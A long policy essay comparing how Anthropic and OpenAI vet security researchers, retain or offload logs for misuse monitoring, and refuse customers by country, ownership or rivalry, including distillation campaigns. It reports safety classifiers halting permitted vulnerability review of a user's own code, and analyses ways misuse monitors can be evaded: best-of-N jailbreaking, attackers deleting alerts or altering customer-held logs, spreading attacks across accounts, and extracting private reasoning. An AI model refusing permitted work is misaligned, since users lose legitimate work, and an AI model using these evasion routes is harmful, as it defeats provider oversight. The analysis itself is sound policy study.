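Axios reported in August 2026 that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several companies' models. The following month, in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, the German blogger van de Meer (2026) described a coding session in which a classifier labelled the work as cybersecurity, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped answering, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. According to the notice shown, the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security. Van de Meer wrote that the classifiers also examine files and search results that the model reads, so a user may not know what caused the block. Van de Meer applied to the verification programme the same day and obtained access.

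In November 2026 another developer, a self-described senior product engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for simple vulnerabilities in the engineer's own project. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tool found one that took a single line to fix, and that the safeguards then stopped the work. The tool referred the developer to Anthropic's programme for exceptions, but the developer instead finished the review with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model running in the European Union. The blog post about it received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News.

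Anthropic's rules allowed what the developer was doing. Its usage policy explicitly permits security research on systems the user owns, and in early October the company had said that every customer could still find vulnerabilities in their own source code. Its later help page mentions reviewing code, patching known issues and triaging alerts, but not finding vulnerabilities. A developer reading that page could reasonably be unsure whether a routine security check needs special approval.

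These individual accounts can't show how often such blocks happen, but they illustrate two outcomes of the same policy. One user had enough reason to hand over identity documents and gained access. The other needed one review of one project and found it easier to switch models. An attacker can also switch, so the provider may lose a legitimate customer while depriving an attacker of little.

Researchers with no employer or public record may find it hardest to prove that they deserve more access. Reuters, in the Claims Journal report, described Defense Access as open to researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Anthropic's current page lists individual researchers without requiring such a record. But a student who has never reported a flaw has little to put in the application's description of past security work, and needs practice to build the record that would make the next application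 convincing. Clearly accepting supervised coursework or work on authorised practice systems as evidence would help such applicants without admitting them to the most dangerous tier.

Developers can also lose access because of the provider's mistake. OpenAI told some Daybreak Blue users that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed their access. It called this "our error" and apologised, but the users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI didn't say how many users lost access or what had gone wrong. If the process had approved people without checking them properly, repeating the checks was reasonable. OpenAI could still have given users notice and a temporary arrangement for work in progress, at least where it had no sign of misuse.

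### OpenAI's claim to use objective criteria

In April 2026 OpenAI said it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use and who doesn't". It promised "clear, objective criteria and methods", such as identity verification, and said it would automate the process over time. The answers to the five questions are mixed.

OpenAI publishes its technical requirements clearly. Applicants must be adults, have a paid plan and own a suitable hardware key, and OpenAI names two key models that don't qualify. It is much vaguer about how it makes the final decision. It considers identity and "trust verification", risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, but applicants can't tell how much they would need to contribute to that community. OpenAI also says that Daybreak isn't available in every region, but its help pages don't list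 the regions.

Most of the requirements address a stated risk. Hardware keys reduce account theft, named projects keep the restricted models away from public traffic, and approval for Red is stricter because of what its models can do. Excluding all individuals from Red is broader than necessary. A company can usually supervise its staff better, but some independent researchers could show written permission from a system's owner and accept closer monitoring. Considering an applicant's value to the security community measures the benefit of admitting them rather than the danger, so a harmless but unremarkable applicant could be rejected.

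An outsider can check a key against a public directory of certified products and confirm that a company exists, but can't repeat the "internal eligibility and suitability checks" that OpenAI runs after verifying a business. Anthropic's list for Red Team Access comes closer to objective criteria, because both sides can look up an accreditation or a public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic still has discretion over the decision, but an applicant has a better idea of what to improve.

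Equal treatment is harder to judge. OpenAI states that buying its services doesn't guarantee Daybreak access, which helps protect small applicants. Its September 2026 initiative, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, also includes subsidised access as part of a $1 billion commitment to organisations that protect essential services. But large security vendors can build restricted models into products through the partner programme, while other Daybreak users can't. If OpenAI approves partners because their products limit what customers can do, it should be willing to approve a small competitor with the same protections, but the Daybreak help pages don't give criteria for comparing the two.

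Anthropic has faced the same problem with its own product, Claude Security, which began using Mythos 5 to scan customers' code in August 2026. In early October, outside developers of similar scanners could only express interest, because Anthropic had not yet opened applications for products. The delay may have had a practical reason, such as the time needed to design a review, but it meant that Anthropic could sell something most competitors could not. Anthropic has since opened applications for constrained products, which removes part of that advantage.

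OpenAI performs worst on giving reasons for refusals and allowing appeals. As with its ordinary identity check, support staff can't override a refusal, and only some applicants may try again. Reapplying is also a poor substitute for asking someone to reconsider the decision. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier it has approved, but it doesn't describe an independent review either.

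OpenAI's criteria for documents and account security are therefore objective, but its criteria for trust are much less so. Automation could make decisions more consistent, but it wouldn't make an unpublished standard clearer to applicants. OpenAI could make it clearer by publishing the kinds of evidence it accepts for each tier.

### Why biology needs a different kind of vetting

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program leaves its safeguards for biological research in force in every tier, so approval for security work doesn't carry over to biology. Access for biologists has to rest on different evidence. A penetration tester can show that the owner of a system agreed to a test, but nobody can give similar permission on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect. A provider would instead have to examine the laboratory, including its biosafety approval, its staff and its planned experiment. The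 case for giving defenders early access is also weaker in biology, because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, while a vaccine against a newly discovered danger may take much longer. OpenAI's automatic checks are already stricter about biological and chemical risks than about hacking.

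## Thirty-day data retention as a condition of access

A provider that has vetted a developer still needs a way to notice if the developer, or a thief using its account, later misuses the model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made monitoring for such misuse a condition of access to two new models: Claude Fable 5, on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5, reserved for approved partners. Anthropic, or the cloud company reselling the model, would keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Customers with zero data retention could keep that arrangement for older models but not for these two.

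Anthropic calls the models under this rule Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes them as a "substantial step up from prior generations" that creates more risk if misused, but gives no test score that would put a model on the list. By November 9, Anthropic had added versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. The rule applies to these models even when a developer buys access through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

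Nothing changed for most customers, because Anthropic already kept their prompts. The rule affected organisations that had obtained zero data retention, often because their data was especially sensitive. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, automated systems scan the stored text, and no employee can read it by default. If the systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes unflagged text after 30 days, but it can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees*. Some customers can hold the encryption keys themselves, though Anthropic's *Using Claude for Legal Work* says this doesn't prevent the safety review.

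### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic's reason is that some misuse becomes visible only when a monitor compares many requests. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and that one honest customer in 100 asks about each step in any given month. If asking about one step is unrelated to asking about the others, only one honest customer in a million ($0.01^3$) asks about all three. A provider that keeps a month of requests can see this rare combination, whereas one that discards each request after answering it sees only single questions that honest customers often ask.

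The reasons are often related. A penetration tester may ask about all three steps in one afternoon, so the provider can use the combination to decide where to look, but not to confirm that the user is an attacker. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave a similar example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

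Anthropic also cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. This is a weaker argument for keeping the text, because a provider could catch many such attacks by counting how often its classifiers flag an account. The provider would still need the text to catch attacks in which no single request looks suspicious enough to flag.

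Anthropic also cites stolen credentials as a reason for retaining data. A thief's requests may each look ordinary but be unlike anything the real customer usually sends, and Anthropic says it has seen this kind of misuse.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" without defending the choice of 30 days. A 30-day window would miss an attacker who asked about one step of an attack in January and another in March. A longer window would catch more of these attacks, but it would also keep more confidential text in storage that a thief could steal or a court could demand.

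In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt it too. Anthropic was willing to take that risk, which suggests that it believed its own argument for the rule.

### What banks, hospitals and law firms objected to

Some customers immediately refused the new terms. Microsoft reportedly barred its employees from using Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the policy, because it feared exposing customer data and corporate details. Microsoft's own Azure customers need approval to switch off human review. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of the rule, so the public lost an independent evaluation of the model.

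For banks, much of the difficulty came from their existing contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company that lets another vendor store sensitive data has to notify all its customers, update contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing. Some of the company's information, such as unpublished financial data, may be open only to people with the right training and clearance, which Anthropic's reviewers do not have.

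European customers also have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It lets an outside company store personal data under a suitable contract, but an organisation must have a lawful reason for the storage and must not keep the data longer than it needs to. A hospital in Lyon, for example, would have to explain why an American company needs to keep its patients' details for 30 days to catch hackers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the problem by reporting that regulated companies could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. The GDPR protects personal data, which a company's trade secrets usually are not. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately calls storage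 by the provider "awkward to sign off".

Under HIPAA, the US federal health privacy law, a company that handles patient information for a hospital is generally the hospital's "business associate" and must sign an agreement to protect the information, as the law firm BCLP explains. HIPAA doesn't forbid the company from storing the information. Anthropic lets customers with such an agreement use Covered Models through its API, with 30-day retention.

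Anthropic's own terms also prevented hospital programmers from using Claude Code with a Covered Model under the agreement. According to help pages quoted by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, the agreement covered Claude Code only with zero data retention, which the new models did not allow. Anthropic has since changed the terms to permit this use.

Lawyers have a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applied that duty to AI in 2024, and Anthropic reads the opinion as requiring reasonable care in choosing and supervising a vendor. Clio, which sells software to law firms, goes further and recommends using tools with zero data retention.

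Courts have not settled the matter. Anthropic cites *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado case in which the court approved wording that lets the parties put confidential material into an AI tool only if the provider's contract forbids it to keep the material beyond what it needs to provide the service. Anthropic could argue that it cannot safely provide Fable without 30 days of logs. An opponent could reply that the service is complete once the model has answered.

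Law firms may also attract more reviews than other customers, for example when a lawyer defending an alleged hacker asks the model what a piece of malicious code does. Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero* predicts that some types of legal work will trigger more reviews than others, though it gives no figures. If that is right, reviewers are more likely to open the files of a criminal defence firm than those of a firm that drafts leases.

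### Anthropic's answer: keep the logs with the customer

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers store the monitoring data themselves. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. As Help Net Security notes, these were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the market.

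A customer stores the record of its prompts and the model's answers in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, protected with its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this record for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the text.

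Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A bank could therefore move its logs to its own storage but still leave human review to Anthropic. Even the most private setup may allow human review in some cases. Scott DePasquale, who runs a risk centre for large American financial companies, said its members had helped define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic's announcement does not list those conditions.

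EFS is free, but the customer pays its cloud company to store and move the data, and needs someone to read the alerts. At a six-person start-up, that may be the same programmer who caused the alert, whereas a large bank already employs a security team for this.

Until EFS was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models, but only for internal business applications. For example, a hospital that qualified could use Fable on its patient records with zero data retention, but a start-up selling a Fable-based product to that hospital could offer the same protection only under terms agreed with Anthropic. Anthropic says it is working to extend the option to more products, but it does not publish its eligibility criteria.

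### OpenAI's answer: send the provider a category and a severity

OpenAI had previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP) on August 19, shortly before Anthropic announced EFS. OpenAI agreed that a monitor must sometimes compare requests but wanted to keep offering zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that adds this comparison to the existing checks on single requests.

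In one version, the customer stores its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. In the other, OpenAI stores them but the customer controls the encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff have no copy. In both versions, automated systems read related exchanges together. When they detect a risk, the customer receives a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the category of the suspected activity and its severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate the alert using its own records and may send some of them to OpenAI to appeal.

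OpenAI, with PSP, and Anthropic, with EFS, both use software to read customers' text and try to keep their own staff from seeing it, but they differ on who is alerted to a problem. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), compared PSP with Anthropic's original 30-day rule, under which Anthropic kept enough content to investigate a case itself. Under PSP, Gogia said, OpenAI gets the alert, but the customer keeps the content needed to investigate it. Under EFS, as Anthropic describes it, the alert also goes to the customer.

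OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer's use of a model after notifying the customer in writing. It lists two replacements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs that its staff may review only if the law requires it. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and staff may then read content that a classifier has flagged. The table compares these arrangements with OpenAI's ordinary logs and Anthropic's 30-day rule, assuming that an EFS customer has turned on all three options.

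| Arrangement | Who stores the text and who holds the keys | What automated review reads | Who receives the alert | Can the provider's staff read the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ordinary logs | OpenAI holds both, for up to 30 days | Single requests and stored logs | OpenAI | Yes |
| OpenAI's zero data retention | Nobody stores it after processing | Each request separately | OpenAI, as a limited signal | No |
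| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company stores it; some customers hold the keys | Requests from the whole period | Anthropic or the cloud company | Yes, if flagged |
| EFS | The customer holds both | A rolling window of requests | The customer | Anthropic says it needs no human review |
| Zero data retention with PSP | The customer holds both | Related requests together | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | No, unless the customer shares it |
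| Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI stores it; the customer holds the keys, according to the August preview | Flagged content and a sample of requests | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity, according to the preview | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI holds both, for flagged content | Each request, to decide what to keep | OpenAI | Yes, if flagged |

OpenAI can suspend an account under any of its arrangements. Anthropic says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with temporary zero data retention. In its EFS announcement, Anthropic doesn't explain whether it can suspend an account because of an alert that goes only to the customer.

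Under all its arrangements, including zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material and reviews them manually, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. If the classifier mistakenly flags a clinical photograph uploaded by a paediatric hospital, an OpenAI employee might therefore see it. Some API features also need to store data to work. A developer that uploads files for later use or fine-tunes a model through the API leaves data with OpenAI, even if the rest of its traffic has zero data retention.

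### What was available by December 2026

OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP and publish a technical white paper in September. Its November 2026 documentation refers to the white paper and treats zero data retention with PSP as a working option. Customers must set up storage they control and meet further technical requirements. The documentation does not give the number of customers using this option. Early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web.

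EFS was becoming available more slowly. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. At about the same time, Anthropic's help page still said EFS would roll out in phases. Some customers probably had it by then, while others were still waiting or using the temporary arrangement.

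### When the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer works well if somebody has stolen its credentials. In the Storm-2139 case, a company that received such an alert could have replaced its API keys and cut off the thieves' access. Alerts also work against a dishonest employee if they go to the security team and not to that employee.

Sending misuse alerts to the customer fails if the customer is the attacker. Suppose four people register a consulting firm, get access to a powerful model and use it to plan break-ins. The monitoring detects this and alerts the firm, but one of the four deletes the alert. They have also learned which of their requests gave them away, so they are better off than if no alert had been sent.

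Anthropic has some protection against this, since its real-time classifiers can still block a dangerous request and it can refuse EFS to companies it doesn't trust. The second safeguard may explain why it rolled out EFS by eligibility, since a large bank is unlikely to be a front for criminals. But small, honest developers then have to wait for a privacy protection because they resemble dishonest ones. Anthropic could reduce the risk for both by receiving a copy of the most serious alerts without the text, as OpenAI does under PSP.

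PSP works better against the fake consulting firm, because OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can close the account. But the firm still receives the full alert. OpenAI could delay the details of severe alerts by a few days, or send them only to a security contact whose identity it has checked, though a fake firm could supply that contact too.

Both designs also depend on records that the customer controls, and a dishonest customer might delete or alter them. The monitoring system would have to detect any deletion or change and suspend the account until the customer explained it. Neither company's announcement describes such a check, but it would be easy to justify as a condition of access because it reveals nothing about what the customer wrote.

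Attacks that use several customers' accounts are harder to detect. Anthropic originally defended retention partly because misuse can spread across accounts. EFS can compare three accounts in one bank's storage, but if the accounts belong to three unrelated companies, each with its own keys, the monitor must either read all three stores together or combine signals taken from each. Banks may object to having their records mixed with another company's, since they agreed only to monitoring of their own. Combining signals loses information, so three alerts marked "cyber, medium" on the same morning could come from one attack or from three routine security tests.

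### Judging an appeal without the evidence

An alert's category and severity may justify an investigation, but they are weak grounds for closing an account. In the earlier example, the lawyer defending an alleged hacker asks the model over two weeks to explain the malicious code, compare its versions and work out what each was meant to do. OpenAI receives an alert for high-severity cyber activity, but a criminal improving the same code could have triggered an identical alert.

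The lawyer can appeal by showing OpenAI the conversations, but they contain a client's confidences, and the client may refuse to let the lawyer disclose them. A developer testing its own website could readily send the whole record. The customers who most need PSP would therefore find its appeal process hardest to use.

A dishonest customer could share its records with OpenAI but leave out the incriminating parts of a conversation. The system could guard against this by giving OpenAI a cryptographic fingerprint of each exchange, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. OpenAI could then check, without having stored the text, that the customer had sent complete, unaltered exchanges. For privileged material, an independent lawyer could read the record and tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified.

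Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of these designs in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of a conference talk. Gogia, too, thought such a system could be built and that the difficulty was verification.

EFS avoids part of the problem, because an alert that goes only to the customer does not by itself cause anyone to lose access. But if Anthropic suspended an account for another reason, such as repeated blocks by its real-time classifiers, it would still lack evidence, because the records would be in the customer's storage.

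### Software that reads what staff cannot

Software has to decrypt encrypted text somewhere before it can find a pattern in it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a review written before OpenAI's white paper was due, distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. The provider writes the software and decides what it looks for, so a customer that accepts monitoring for cyberattacks this year may find next year that an update has added other subjects.

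Confidential computing could make the promise easier to check. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes its main component, a trusted execution environment, as an isolated part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for the computation. Remote attestation lets an outside party verify which program is running inside. A customer could then release its keys only to a monitoring program that it or an auditor had examined, and withhold them if the program changed.

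Tetali argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than a written policy. OpenAI's August preview and Anthropic's announcement of EFS do not mention them, and Tetali's summary does not tie them to PSP by name. The methods would make the monitoring slower to improve, because the provider could not quickly add a check for a newly discovered attack if every customer had to approve each new version of the program. Automatic approval would avoid that delay, but attestation would then protect customers much less.

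Customer-held records also differ from true zero data retention because a copy exists. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) distinguishes where a mandatory copy is kept from whether there is one. This distinction matters in court. In The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had none of their data to preserve. An EFS customer has 30 days of logs in its own account, and its opponents in a lawsuit may ask for them.

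### The five questions applied to retention

Anthropic publishes the retention rule clearly. It lists every Covered Model with the date the rule began to apply and explains who may read the data, so developers can see the condition before writing any code. But they can't predict whether the next model will be covered, because a "substantial step up" has no fixed measure.

The original rule was broader than the risk required, at least for some customers. It applied to every prompt sent to a Covered Model, whether the customer was testing a network or translating a menu. In August Anthropic called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks, but on September 1 it waived the requirement for eligible customers, before EFS was ready to replace it. The waiver may mean that Anthropic considered those customers low-risk, or that it feared losing them to OpenAI. Either way, it could have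 exempted them from the start, in June.

Outsiders can easily check whether a model is covered, but not whether a customer qualifies for the exemption. The exemption is also uneven, since a large company can get zero data retention for its internal tools, while a small developer building a similar tool to sell needs a separate agreement. Customers can apply to Anthropic through a form, but Anthropic does not promise in its published terms to explain a refusal or allow an appeal. OpenAI has a clearer process for challenging misuse decisions, but its criteria for approving zero data retention are no easier to find.

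Anthropic hasn't published figures on how many attacks it detected only because it had kept the text, though it has the data to produce them. Between June and September it held a rolling 30 days of traffic from customers who would otherwise have had zero data retention. It could count how many of the misuse cases it confirmed in that period had been missed by its single-request checks, then repeat the count with windows of one day, one week and two weeks. If retaining text for a week revealed nearly as many cases as retaining it for 30 days, Anthropic could shorten the period without giving up much safety.

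## Refusing developers by country, ownership or rivalry

A developer that proves its identity, accepts monitoring and follows every rule on use can still lose access because of its location, owners or products. OpenAI refuses developers in certain countries. Anthropic also refuses companies in permitted countries if their owners are Chinese. It has cut off an American rival and a start-up that the rival was reportedly about to buy.

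### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where developers may use its API. In 2024 neither mainland China nor Hong Kong was on it, but developers there used the API anyway. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that OpenAI had stopped some requests made through VPNs but enforced its limits lightly. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in China that they would lose access on July 9. The measure also affected other unsupported countries, such as Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A spokeswoman quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024) said, without giving a reason, that OpenAI was taking "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions.

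Developers could break the rule without knowing it. The Decoder reported on one who was warned about traffic from unsupported regions and tried to comply, but could not tell which of several API keys was responsible. After the developer asked repeatedly, OpenAI's support team said the requests came from China or Hong Kong. They made up about 5% of the developer's traffic and apparently came through a small program running on servers owned by Cloudflare, a network company.

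Some Chinese companies could still use OpenAI's models after the block, because Microsoft kept selling them through Azure to eligible enterprise customers in China, from data centres outside the country. A start-up in Shenzhen could therefore lose access to the API while a larger firm in the same city kept using the same model. This makes sense if Microsoft knew its enterprise customers better than OpenAI knew the people who had signed up through a VPN. But in that case, the block used country as a rough substitute for the real concern, which was how well the seller knew the customer.

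OpenAI's Chinese competitors benefited at once. Alibaba and the AI laboratory Zhipu posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their models, and Baidu made its own offer.

### Anthropic's 50% rule

Anthropic did not sell to China either, but Chinese companies could still get access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) ended this on September 4 by denying access to organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from unsupported countries, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by companies based in those countries.

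Anthropic could also exclude a company below the 50% threshold, because majority ownership is only one example of control. A Chinese shareholder might, for example, hold 40% of a company but appoint most of its board. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how to count ownership through a chain of companies. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore company, which owns 60% of a software firm in London. The Beijing company's economic share of the London firm is only 36% ($0.6 \times 0.6$), but it can outvote the Singapore company's other shareholders, and the Singapore company can outvote the London firm's. The announcement's emphasis on control suggests that the London firm is excluded.

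One of Anthropic's reasons was that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer. It also said that subsidiaries could use Claude to build applications that end up serving the Chinese military, distil Anthropic's models, and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" based in the United States and allied countries. The last reason is partly commercial, since Anthropic is one of those companies.

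OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* listed ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect, and said it took effect immediately. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's willingness to give up that much money suggests that it probably believes at least some of its security argument, although it may also have expected to lose more by helping its competitors.

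The argument about legal compulsion is strongest for a subsidiary whose parent runs an AI laboratory or works for the military. It is weaker for a company such as Volvo Cars, a Swedish car maker that also seems to fall under the rule as written, because the Chinese group Geely owned most of its shares in 2025.

Anthropic has since published better evidence for its regional restrictions. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes researchers in state-supported programmes who used Claude to study and redesign toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or weapons. Anthropic's biological classifier is designed to stop novices from making known weapons, so it let most of this work through. The classifier could not determine what the researchers intended, but Anthropic banned their accounts in May 2026 for evading the regional restrictions.

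The same report shows that such a rule also excludes civilian research. In 30 days of activity linked to what the report calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Why providers object to distillation

AI companies often distil their own models, training a smaller one on a larger one's answers to make a cheaper version. In October 2024 OpenAI began selling developers a service for distilling its models. OpenAI could still monitor the resulting models and charge for their use. Providers object when a competitor makes a copy that they do not control.

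Their security argument is that a copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. It comes without the classifiers that screen the original's traffic, and it refuses dangerous requests only if its makers train it to. Anthropic adds that a copy can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the exchanges used to train it contain little about those subjects, because it also acquires general reasoning skills. Anthropic says its own research found this but gives no measurements in the report.

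A laboratory can add or omit safeguards whether it distils a model or trains one from scratch. Distillation poses a particular danger because it saves time and money, so a model without safeguards may arrive sooner and from a company that could not otherwise have built it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that distillation also undermines American export controls on advanced chips. Just Security cites an estimate that the United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes distillation as part of a Chinese effort to overcome that disadvantage.

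The same savings cause the provider's commercial loss, because it pays to develop the original model and then has to compete with a cheaper imitation. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, became famous for a model that reportedly cost only $5.6 million to train. American agencies now argue that this figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

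### What the laboratories alleged

In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it published no figures. In exchanges with reviewers published that September alongside its paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied that its R1 model had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained some text written by OpenAI's models.

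In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report covered seven companies. The table gives its counts, nearly all of which are minimums.

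| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
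| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | |

The February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer could reach through ordinary use of a coding tool. A limit on each account would have caught little, so Anthropic had to find out which accounts were linked. It says it used internet addresses, payment patterns and other data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

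The totals are a poor measure of how much each company learned. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as their own, saving at least some of the exchanges for training. Those customers' private data reached an American company without their knowledge. One customer, who Anthropic thinks is probably connected to the Chinese military, asked what appeared to be Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. The request went to Claude, so if Anthropic is right, its restrictions did not stop the kind of use it most wanted to prevent.

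In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and wrote that the companies had probably acted with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

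At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an effort, first seen in early July, to extract the private reasoning the company's models produce while working on a task. OpenAI said the operators manipulated the models but did not break into its systems.

### How the accused and their defenders replied

The companies have mostly said little. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded by the time TechInformed published its report, and in June Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's government rejected the July accusation against Moonshot and said the country's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Martindale's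 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that in September the government warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

Other critics question the evidence. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quoted researchers who saw no proof of the July accusation. Some of them pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for blaming people associated with Moonshot. Only the provider has the full logs. Publishing them would expose customers' data and the provider's detection methods, but the provider could let an independent investigator examine them in confidence. The American agencies support the companies' account, but they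 are not neutral, since their government is competing with China over AI.

Some critics see a double standard. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's complaint with the company's own $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. He is right that it is common, but that doesn't rebut the charge of using fake accounts. Anthropic's conduct towards authors doesn't make a copied model any safer, but it does weaken the company's claim to be defending a principle about intellectual property.

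The dispute is unlikely to reach a court soon. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies lobby their government instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A provider could sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to prove who controlled an account opened in a false name.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and the clause against competing models

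Anthropic has also refused American companies. In June 2025 it cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had been selling to Windsurf, a start-up with a popular AI coding tool. Windsurf's chief executive said it had received less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy the start-up. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said at a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to keep it for lasting customers.

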